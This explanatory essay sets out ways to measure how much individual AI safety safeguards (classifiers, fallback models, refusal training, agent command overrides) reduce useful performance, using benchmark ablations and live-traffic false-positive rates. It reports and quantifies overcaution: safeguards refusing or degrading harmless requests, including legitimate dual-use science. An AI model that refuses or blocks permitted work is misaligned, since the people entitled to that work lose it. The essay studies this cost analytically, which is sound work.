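# Measuring the performance cost of individual AI safety interventions

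## What counts as a safety intervention and what its cost means

The safety measures that companies build into AI systems sometimes interfere with ordinary work. For example, a chatbot might decline a harmless chemistry question, or a coding agent, which is a language model that carries out programming tasks by running commands itself, might have to find another approach because an automatic check blocked a command. The performance cost of a safety measure is the amount of useful work the system loses because of it, excluding losses caused by the model's weaknesses or by other safety measures. Developers can use an estimate of this cost to choose which measure to refine, and outsiders can use it to check a company's complaint that a particular measure reduces performance too much.

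A safeguard is a component that can change what a system does for safety reasons. An intervention is one occasion on which a safeguard changes what the user receives or what the agent does. A safeguard can run without intervening. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one such safeguard, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. A short instruction added after each of Claude's answers makes the model rate the conversation for possible misuse. This method wrongly flags about 1% of innocent conversations. The user already has the answer by then, so a wrong flag uses some computing and perhaps a reviewer's attention, but doesn't reduce the model's capability.

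### The main kinds of safeguard

The oldest kind of safety intervention is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests by itself. This training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so there is no separate part to switch off.

A classifier is a separate, smaller model that decides whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe reads the main model's internal activations on all traffic and passes on whatever looks cyber-related. A second language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it.

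Once a classifier fires, the system can refuse the request or fall back to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose fallback to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if the classifier fires before any output, the user sees only the weaker model's answer. If it fires midway, the partial answer stays and the weaker model continues from there. Later turns in the same conversation can then go straight to the weaker model, with no marker in the text. A single firing can therefore lower the quality of a long run of harmless turns, most of which a count of fallback markers would miss.

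Safety instructions in the system prompt (the text an operator places before the conversation) work differently because they can affect every answer. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and then on its consumer site with one. The share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. The test added the whole prompt at once, so the safety instructions may account for only part of the 0.34-point increase in refusals.

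The last kind is the override, which stops or replaces an action that an agent was about to take. A person can do this by rejecting a permission prompt, and an automatic rule can do it too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system for the company's coding agent. A classifier reviews commands with real potential for damage before they run. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

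### Why one score for the whole system is not enough

A deployed product usually contains several safety interventions, and its composite score, which measures the model, safeguards and fallback together, mixes their effects. Suppose a product solves 82 of 100 benchmark tasks (the numbers here are invented). The model itself may be able to solve only 82. Or it may be able to solve 90, but a classifier sent 20 tasks to a fallback model, which solved 10 of them where the main model would have solved 18. Or the model may be able to solve 90, but its training led it to refuse eight of those. The remedy would be a better model in the first case, a narrower classifier in the second, and new training in the third, but no one can tell from the composite score alone which case applies.

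Fable 5.1 is a real case of the same problem. Its classifiers fired consistently across every cyber evaluation that Anthropic ran, so it performed almost the same on those tasks as Opus 4.8, the fallback model. The same weights, sold to vetted customers as Mythos with looser safeguards, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Someone who saw only the Fable 5.1 results would wrongly conclude that the new model was no better at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8.

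Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish evaluations from both before and after safety measures, because a model that merely lacks knowledge can look safe. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to set off the filters, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but o1 scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%. The compliance rates alone don't show how much capability the safeguards were holding back in each model.

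Logs only partly help distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. Bricken and colleagues note that Anthropic's API labels both "refusal". A second field normally names the classifier responsible for a block, but it can be empty.

### From the alignment tax to a cost per request

The general idea is older than these products. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the notion to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It meant the capability an AI system loses by being aligned with human aims. The *alignment tax* page on the discussion site LessWrong describes the extreme case, in which an aligned system loses all performance, and Christiano's two responses: find the will to accept the loss, or do research that reduces it.

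The tax compares one whole system with another. Pricing a single component takes a finer definition. Take a request *x* and one safeguard. Let V₀(x) be the value of what the user would get without the safeguard, and V₁(x) the value of what the user would get with it, everything else being equal. The cost of the safeguard on that request is

c(x) = V₀(x) − V₁(x)

Statisticians call V₀ and V₁ potential outcomes. Both are well defined for every request, but only one happens. The other is the counterfactual, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from estimating it.

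"Everything else being equal" includes the other safeguards, which makes c(x) a marginal cost: the change when one safeguard comes or goes and the rest stay put. This has an odd consequence. If a classifier blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway, the classifier's cost on that request is zero, even though the user got nothing. The cost can also be negative. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepared to delete the copies on the remote server. If the user had meant only the local ones, blocking that command saves value. (Judging an override properly also requires asking what else the agent could have done, and that comparison leads to the notion of regret.)

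From c(x) come three different totals, and published figures often leave it unclear which one is meant. The total cost C is the sum of c(x) over all the requests in some period. Dividing C by the number of interventions gives the cost per intervention, which describes how bad it is to be stopped. The cost per request divides C by all requests, including those the safeguard let through. The last two are linked. If t is the trigger rate (the share of requests on which the safeguard fires), c̄ the average loss when it fires, and k the average burden it places on every request whether it fires or not, then

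cost per request = t · c̄ + k

A trigger rate should always be reported with its unit. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session may hold one question or several hundred, so we cannot use this figure in the formula above without knowing how long sessions are. Per-command and per-session rates can differ greatly. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of an agent's commands and the errors are independent, it will wrongly block at least one command in about 55% of 200-command sessions.

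### Four things a safeguard can take away

The value in these formulas can drop because a weaker model gives a lower-quality answer or because a refusal removes the answer entirely. Both losses occur only when the safeguard intervenes, so they are part of c̄.

Delay and computing expense can fall on every request that the safeguard screens, which is why the formula needs k. Human approval is the slowest safeguard. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, although this measures how often work stops, not how long each stop lasts. The automatic check also adds some delay, so Anthropic lets file edits inside the user's project skip it. When the check blocks a harmless command, Claude usually has to retry once.

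A customer's invoice is a poor measure of what a safeguard costs to run, because the customer may not pay for all the computing. The auto-mode classifier uses a small number of extra tokens (the chunks of text by which providers meter usage) for each command. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for these tokens and took on the expense itself. Fallback billing works similarly. Bricken and colleagues explain that customers are not charged for the input of a request blocked before any output, and that they pay a discounted rate for the input when the request is retried on the weaker model.

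Losses measured in value, seconds and dollars cannot be added without converting them to a common unit, and any conversion rate is a judgement about what users' time and answers are worth. Reporting the four losses side by side is usually clearer.

### Harmful requests and the blurred line

So far, c(x) has made no distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It counts a refusal as a loss even when the user wants working malware, which the safeguard is meant to withhold. In a test mode that blocked flagged requests outright, Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. A capability benchmark would record this as a severe drop in performance, although the safeguard did exactly what it was designed to do. Cost figures should therefore sum c(x) over harmless requests only. The harm that a safeguard prevents goes in a separate harm ledger,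 where it can be compared with the harm that interventions cause.

That rule works only if someone can sort the requests, and many of them are dual-use. The same question can serve a defender or an attacker, a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and its wording may be identical whoever sends it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

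Companies settle the matter by policy. Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs because attackers more commonly work that way. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs. Its biology classifiers deliberately cover dual-use research, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic counts a block in the safety margin as a false positive, since the classifier isn't meant to catch that content. It counts a block on a legitimate virologist's dual-use question as correct, although the virologist loses just as much either way.

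### An invented service

The following example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 500 are harmful. Its one classifier flags 2,000 requests, of which 450 are harmful.

| Requests per day | Classifier fires | Classifier does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,550 | 97,950 | 99,500 |
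| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The trigger rate is 2% of requests. Recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, is 450 / 500, or 90%. Precision, the share of stopped requests that are harmful, is 450 / 2,000, or 22.5%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier stops, is 1,550 / 99,500, or about 1.56%.

The last two figures describe the same 1,550 mistakes. More than three quarters of blocks are wrong, yet fewer than 2% of harmless requests are blocked, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. A company or its critics can quote whichever figure suits them. Precision is a bad measure of cost because it also depends on how many requests are harmful. If only 50 requests a day were harmful and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would drop to about 2.8%, while the number of harmless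 users affected would barely change.

For the cost itself, let a full answer be worth 1 unit, a fallback answer 0.8 and a refusal 0, and ignore delay and computing. With fallback, each of the 1,550 false positives loses 0.2 units:

1,550 × (1 − 0.8) = 310 units a day

With outright refusal, each of these requests loses the full unit, for a total of 1,550 units a day. Averaged over all 100,000 requests, the loss is 0.0031 units per request with fallback and 0.0155 with refusal. Refusal therefore loses five times as much as fallback, even though precision, recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both. However, fallback also sends the 450 harmful requests to the weaker model, so it protects people only to the extent that this model cannot do the damage or refuses to.

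In the example, every request is clearly harmful or harmless. Suppose 400 of the 1,550 false positives came from professionals doing legitimate dual-use work, and the operator's policy counts flagging such work as correct. The operator would then report 1,150 false positives, a precision of 42.5% and a daily cost of 230 units with fallback, although users would still lose 310 units.

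## Testing the same model with and without a safeguard

The invented service came with a value for every answer, but a real system's values have to be measured. The most direct way is to run the same tasks twice, once with the safeguard on and once with it off, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation. The difference between the two scores estimates how much adding the safeguard lowers performance on those tasks.

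### How an ablation works

The tester first makes sure that both runs use the same model weights. Otherwise, the comparison also measures differences in training. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 80.2% on OfficeQA, a set of questions about historical US Treasury documents, with its safeguards on. Mythos 5, from the previous generation, scored 79.0% without those safeguards. The 1.2-point difference doesn't show that safeguards raise the score, because the two models have different weights.

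The tasks and settings also have to match. Settings include the time limit, the maximum length of an answer, how long the model may think, and the harness, the software that gives the model its task and runs its commands. Anthropic counted an OfficeQA run as incorrect if it used up the output limit, so a shorter limit for the model with the safeguard would have made the safeguard appear to reduce performance. Earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a command line, were very sensitive to time limits and computing resources.

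Next, the tester turns one safeguard on or off and keeps everything else the same, which is harder than it sounds. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, tested a safeguard that scores each step of a model's written reasoning for reliance on stereotypes and inserts a prompt to reconsider when the running total passes a threshold. They compared this with inserting generic messages at fixed intervals. Because the triggered messages also named the suspected fault, the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of wording, as they acknowledge.

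Both versions then have to run from the start, several times each. Kim and colleagues point out that an intervention changes everything the model writes afterwards. Reusing old transcripts would take less compute, but it would only show how often a different threshold would have triggered an intervention, not how accurate the model would have been.

Finally, the tester compares the scores task by task. Let m be the model's pass rate on a task with the safeguard off, and f its pass rate on the same task with the safeguard on. Over K tasks,

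average cost = (1/K) · Σ (m − f)

This average equals the difference between the two overall scores, so it may seem pointless to go through the tasks one at a time. The benefit is in the uncertainty. Suppose a safeguard lowers the pass rate by 30 points on 11 of 66 tasks and does nothing on the other 55, for an average cost of 5 points. Suppose also that pass rates vary a lot between tasks, with a standard deviation of 35 points. If we treat the 66 tasks as a sample from a larger pool and compare only the two averages as if they came from separate samples, the standard error of the gap is about 6.1 points, more than the gap itself. Using the differences on each task, it is about 1.4 points. Hard tasks are hard for both versions, and subtracting task by task removes that variation. (Both figures leave out the luck of individual runs.)

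### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Few companies publish scores for the same model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic did so in September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. It ran Mythos 5.1 ten times and Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which cover areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 passed 60.9% of its trials and Fable 5.1 passed 55.8%, a gap of 5.1 points.

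Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The larger value presumably belongs to Mythos 5.1, which had fewer trials. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(2.0² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.6 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 10.1 points. If both standard errors were 2 points, the interval would run from −0.4 to 10.6 and include zero. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, wrote that the gap is real because the standard error is about two points per model. That is too confident, since the relevant error is that of the difference. A real loss is still likely, because some tasks went to a weaker model, but the data are compatible with a loss of one point or of nine.

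This calculation may overstate the uncertainty for these particular 66 tasks. The published errors are close to what one gets by treating every trial as independent, with the same chance of success (√(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) ≈ 1.9 points). But a task that the model always passes adds no random variation, so the true run-to-run error is probably smaller. The uncertainty could be larger when generalizing to other tasks of the same kind. On a sister benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points from a similar number of trials and attributes most of that uncertainty to the choice of tasks. Working out the uncertainty here would require scores for each task, not just the two averages.

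Anthropic attributes the gap to false positives. In a footnote that paddo quotes from the launch page, the company wrote that the gap "reflects the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". None of the areas in the benchmark is cybersecurity, so paddo treats the 5.1 points, about 8% of the Mythos 5.1 score, as a loss on work that the safeguards weren't meant to affect. That seems right, although the footnote doesn't identify the tasks. The footnote also shows that the test measured the effect of safeguards that Anthropic was already replacing.

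The comparison can't separate the performance effects of the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, because Mythos 5.1 relaxes both. It also doesn't measure the effect of refusals that Anthropic trained into the weights, because both versions have them.

The older pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how much the performance loss depends on the tasks. The table combines Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores with figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the Fable 5 system card.

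| Benchmark | Model generation | Mythos (%) | Fable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

The two SWE-bench tests use ordinary software repairs, and OSWorld-Verified uses tasks on a desktop computer. The safeguards barely lowered scores on any of them. This fits Anthropic's (2026) summary in the Fable 5 system card that Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger. The 3-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 deserves little weight by itself, because two measurements of Fable 5 differed by almost as much. Anthropic measured it at 42.0%, and the public leaderboard listed it at 44.5%.

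For Terminal-Bench 2.1 there is one more useful number. According to the website Agentpedia, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. If the classifiers had no effect on the remaining trials, the whole 3.7-point gap came from that fifth, and the average loss per diverted trial was

3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points

This figure, the c̄ of the cost-per-request formula, is surprisingly large. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the full benchmark, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the classifiers had picked trials at random and Opus 4.8 had done each one from start to finish, the gap would have been 0.209 × 5.3, or about 1.1 points. Perhaps the classifiers fired mostly on tasks where Mythos 5 has a large lead, or switching models mid-task itself hurts performance. Chance may also explain part of the gap.

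Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The pair therefore allows the same ablation. The 5.1-point figure shouldn't be applied to it, because the model is new and Anthropic has since changed the safeguards that caused the earlier gap.

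### When testers have only the guarded model

Outsiders usually can't run an ablation. When independent organisations tested Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public, so they could only sort the guarded product's results into tasks that Fable 5 had answered itself and tasks that the classifiers had diverted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that testers had to search the logs to identify the diverted tasks, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log event.

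Sorted this way, the composite score S is a weighted average:

S = (1 − q) · M + q · F

Here q is the share of tasks diverted, M is the score on the tasks that the main model answered itself, and F is the score on the diverted tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with outcomes that can be checked, gives an example. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. On the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, and overall it was 22.0%. Solving for q gives

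q = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 0.8 / 5.2 ≈ 15%

The same article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. With q at 35%, the composite would be 21.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since it only allows q to be between 13% and 17%. The two shares may be based on different counts; the larger one might, for instance, include every task on which a refusal happened in any run. Anyone who uses the formula should check that q counts the same units as the scores.

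This is especially important on long tasks. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and its documentation, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with classifiers on and Opus 5 as the fallback. The fallback completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes but under 1% of all turns. If q is counted in episodes, F is the score on mixed episodes in which the main model did nearly all the work, so it is weak evidence of how well the fallback model performs.

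It is tempting to read 22.8 − 17.6 = 5.2 points as what the safeguard costs on a diverted task. It isn't, because the two scores come from different tasks. The classifiers chose which tasks to divert, and they chose them by subject: testers found that they flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Those tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. The cost depends on how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted tasks without the safeguard, which nobody measured. Call that missing score M′. Then

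M − F = (M′ − F) + (M − M′)

The first bracket is the real loss on diverted tasks. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks, and it would exist even if the safeguard did no harm. The cost over the whole benchmark is q · (M′ − F), which varies a good deal with M′:

| Fable 5's missing score on diverted tasks, M′ (%) | Loss on each diverted task (points) | Loss over the whole benchmark (points) |
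|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| 17.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 22.8 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 30.0 | 12.4 | 1.9 |

Another model's scores can help show which row is closest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic's classifiers don't affect, passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 24.0% of all tasks. With q at 15%, it must have passed about 25% of the diverted tasks, so these were slightly easier for it than the rest. If they were also easier for Fable 5, M′ was above 22.8% and the simple subtraction understates the loss. This is weak evidence, since rounding alone could move the 25% by almost a point and the two models may be good at different things. An ablation measures M′ directly by running the unguarded model on the diverted tasks.

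### How to score a blocked task

The formula assumes that a fallback model answers every diverted task. Often none does, and the tester has to decide how to score blocked tasks. Counting them as failures gives (1 − q) · M, retrying them on the fallback model gives the full composite, and leaving them out gives M alone. On Agents' Last Exam, these rules produce scores of 19.3%, 22.0% and 22.8% respectively for the same behaviour by the same model.

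Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th.

Since only the treatment of refusals changed, the difference of 37.6 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have stopped more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions, so its accuracy on those was at least 89%.

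The 37.6 points therefore measure how much the fallback contributed, not how much performance users with fallback lose to the classifiers. The guarded system with fallback scored 93.2% out of a possible 100%, so diversion can't have lowered the score on this test by more than 6.8 points. For users who get only a refusal, the loss could be as high as 44.4 points.

The right way to score blocked requests depends on whose experience the score is meant to describe. According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps fell back to Opus automatically, but requests through the main programming interface were blocked by default unless developers turned fallback on or wrote their own. Counting a block as a failure is therefore accurate for developers who did neither, but misleading for app users. Leaving out blocked tasks describes neither group's experience, though it may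 fairly estimate the model's ability on the topics it is allowed to handle. The choice can make little difference on a broad test. The overall Vals Index dropped only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

A change in how a test handles safeguard interventions can also look like an improvement in the model. Anthropic's launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. But Fable 5 got a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, while Fable 5.1 had a fallback model to finish such tasks. Some of the 14.3-point improvement may come from that difference. If the safeguards had stopped a fifth of Fable 5's tasks (an invented share), its score on the others would have been 17.1 / 0.8, or 21.4%, and the gap would shrink to 10 points.

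On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop computer tasks, both models scored zero on blocked tasks. The loss from each zero depends on how the benchmark awards credit. Fable 5.1 averaged 77.9% when unfinished tasks could earn partial credit and 41.7% when only completed tasks counted. If blocked tasks would otherwise have gone about as well as the rest, blocking 1% of tasks lowers the partial-credit score by nearly 0.8 points and the strict score by about 0.4. Anthropic states that the safeguards probably lowered both models' results on these benchmarks.

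A safeguard can cause missing answers even when it blocks nothing. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, each inserted message used up part of a limited number of reasoning steps, and some models ran out before giving an answer. The researchers treat this as a separate effect that testers can mistake for a loss of accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With the safeguard on, it fails to finish ten questions and gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy is still 80% among finished answers, but drops eight points to 72% if unfinished answers count as wrong. The safeguard hasn't made the model's answers worse, but users get fewer of them, which a higher step limit might fix.

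When tuning their safeguard, Kim and colleagues penalized unfinished answers as much as wrong ones. Otherwise, a very aggressive setting could have looked good just because the model answered fewer questions. The penalty made no difference for the model they tuned on, but they note that it matters for models trained to reason at length, which failed to finish much more often. Publishing both the completion rate and the accuracy of finished answers lets readers either exclude unfinished answers or count them as wrong, since the stricter score is the product of the two (here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72).

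### What a benchmark gap leaves out

A performance gap measured on a benchmark applies to that benchmark's mix of tasks, which differs from the mix users bring. The classifiers fired in a fifth of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but, at launch, in under 5% of real sessions. Multiplying the benchmark's loss per diverted task by the trigger rate in real use would estimate the loss in real use well only if the diverted tasks were alike in both settings. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that are hard for current models, and switching to a weaker model is likely to hurt performance most on those tasks, while someone who asks for help with a short email may not notice any difference.

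Without a score for the unguarded model, evaluators have to guess how much performance is lost on diverted tasks. Some critics object to testing that model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without classifiers describes a version the public can't reach. That is a good reason not to advertise the score as the product's performance, but it doesn't justify giving up the measurement.

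The article's other complaint, that the company can retune its safeguards at any time, is harder to answer. When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the improvement came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. If the Terminal-Bench gap shrank in proportion, it would drop from 5.1 points to about 2, but it might not, because the 60% refers to other tasks.

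A new test would have to be much larger to find out. Under the coin-flip calculation, reducing the standard error of the gap to one point would take about 4,800 trials of each version, or 73 runs of every task, where Anthropic ran ten and fifteen. Comparing the versions task by task would lower that number, as would limiting the extra runs to tasks where the classifiers fire.

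## Estimating cost from live traffic

A benchmark's fixed list of tasks doesn't match everything users ask for, so a company has to look at its live traffic to find out how much a safeguard worsens the service for them. The logs show how often the safeguard fires and, after some grading, how often it fires by mistake. They don't contain the answers that blocked users would have received, so the loss per intervention is much harder to estimate than the number of interventions.

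### Sessions, requests and users

Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes every session in which a safeguard fired, rightly or wrongly, so it is only an upper bound on the share of sessions with a mistaken intervention. A critic quoted by the news site SecurityBrief US misreads it as a "roughly 5% false-positive rate".

The same critic reports that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in tests. Routine terms such as CVEs (catalogue entries for publicly known software flaws) frequently caused a fallback. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which averages over all users. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the safeguards fired in 60% of those, these sessions would add 1.2 percentage points to the overall rate.

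The unit matters as much as the average, because one firing can move the rest of a conversation to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, adds that switching back can set off the classifier again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Suppose that a service has the following week (all numbers invented):

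| Unit | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the classifier fires | 500 | 200,000 | 0.25% |
| Sessions with at least one firing | 400 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Requests that the weaker model answers | 12,000 | 200,000 | 6% |
| Users with at least one firing | 160 | 2,000 | 8% |

All four shares describe the same classifier in the same week, but they range from 0.25% to 8%. A company can therefore report a flattering one without stating anything false.

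Any of these rates can be used to calculate the cost if the loss is measured for the same event that the rate counts. Each firing here leads to 24 weaker answers on average (12,000 / 500). If each weaker answer loses 0.2 units of value, the average loss per firing is 4.8 units, and the cost per request is 0.25% × 4.8 = 0.012 units. Starting from the rate of weaker answers gives the same result, 6% × 0.2 = 0.012. Multiplying the firing rate by the loss per weaker answer (0.25% × 0.2) would understate the cost by a factor of 24.

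Counting fallbacks also misses some interventions. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and provides no fallback, and if a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so a web page can trigger a cyber classifier even if the user never mentioned security. A tester who sorts interventions by the user's message would put that case in the wrong category.

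### How Anthropic measured its cyber false positives

To calculate a false-positive rate from a trigger rate, someone has to decide which requests were harmless. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model then judged whether each session was purely defensive, meaning work such as secure coding, patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's safeguards would block significantly less of this defensive work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's.

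When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported a 60% reduction both in false positives and in all cyber interventions per session in Claude Code. These two reductions would normally differ. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 70 times by mistake and 30 times correctly. Removing 60% of the mistakes leaves 28 mistaken and 30 correct interventions, so the total drops by 42%. For both reductions to be near 60%, either almost all the old interventions were mistakes or the correct ones became rarer too.

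The new permission to search source code for vulnerabilities could explain this. Blocks on such searches were correct under the old rules and have now disappeared. If Anthropic judged the old blocks by the new rules, they would count as false positives, which makes the improvement look larger. Users gain either way, because the system now does work it used to refuse. But the 60% doesn't measure only how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's reported 85% reduction for elementary biology and medical questions is a separate figure and shouldn't be averaged with the 60%.

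Sampling traffic from older models avoids a possible bias in Fable 5's own logs. Fable 5 users may have learned to avoid topics that trigger its classifiers, so its logs would contain too few of those requests. But older models' traffic may underrepresent the longer or harder jobs that people bring to a newer model. For a separate test of vulnerability searches, Anthropic sampled traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, so the sample excluded any searches the probes did not flag.

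Mistakes by the grader can distort the result in either direction. Take 10,000 cyber-related sessions, 9,000 of them defensive and 1,000 offensive. The old classifier blocks 2% of the defensive sessions, the new one blocks 0.8%, and both block all the offensive ones. The true reduction is 60%. Now let the grader mislabel 5% of each group at random. It keeps 8,550 defensive sessions and adds 50 offensive ones, which both classifiers rightly block. The measured rates are

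old: (171 + 50) / 8,600 ≈ 2.6%

new: (68 + 50) / 8,600 ≈ 1.4%

and the measured reduction is only about 46%. Random errors therefore make the classifiers look worse and the improvement look smaller.

Errors that the grader shares with the classifier are more worrying. Both are language models, so the same words may lead both to mistake a defensive session for a harmful one. If the grader discarded half of the 180 defensive sessions that the old classifier wrongly blocked, the measured false-positive rate would be about 1%, half the true rate. A larger sample wouldn't correct this bias. Human experts usually check for it by labeling a few hundred sessions, with extra weight on blocked ones, and the grader's totals are then corrected using the error rates they find.

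Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of which classifiers make more mistakes. Anthropic now charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model-development classifiers block before any output, which it did not do at launch. (Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.) It says it charges for these categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. By elimination, cybersecurity has a higher rate.

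### Precision when the target is rare

Another way to use live traffic is to measure the classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, which falls when harmful requests are rare. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in tests on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Its flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse.

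The last figure follows from the other two. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total shrinks to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92. What this means for innocent users depends on the starting point. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is abusive, and the old tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These rates are invented.) Applying OpenAI's reduction gives, per million uploads:

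| | Abusive images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 0.10% |
| New tool | 90 | 477 | 16% | 0.05% |

The new tool correctly passes 99.95% of harmless images, but about five in six of its flags are still wrong. Precision is the right measure for the team that reviews the flags, because it determines how many images they must look at to find one case, while the false-positive rate matters to someone uploading a harmless photo.

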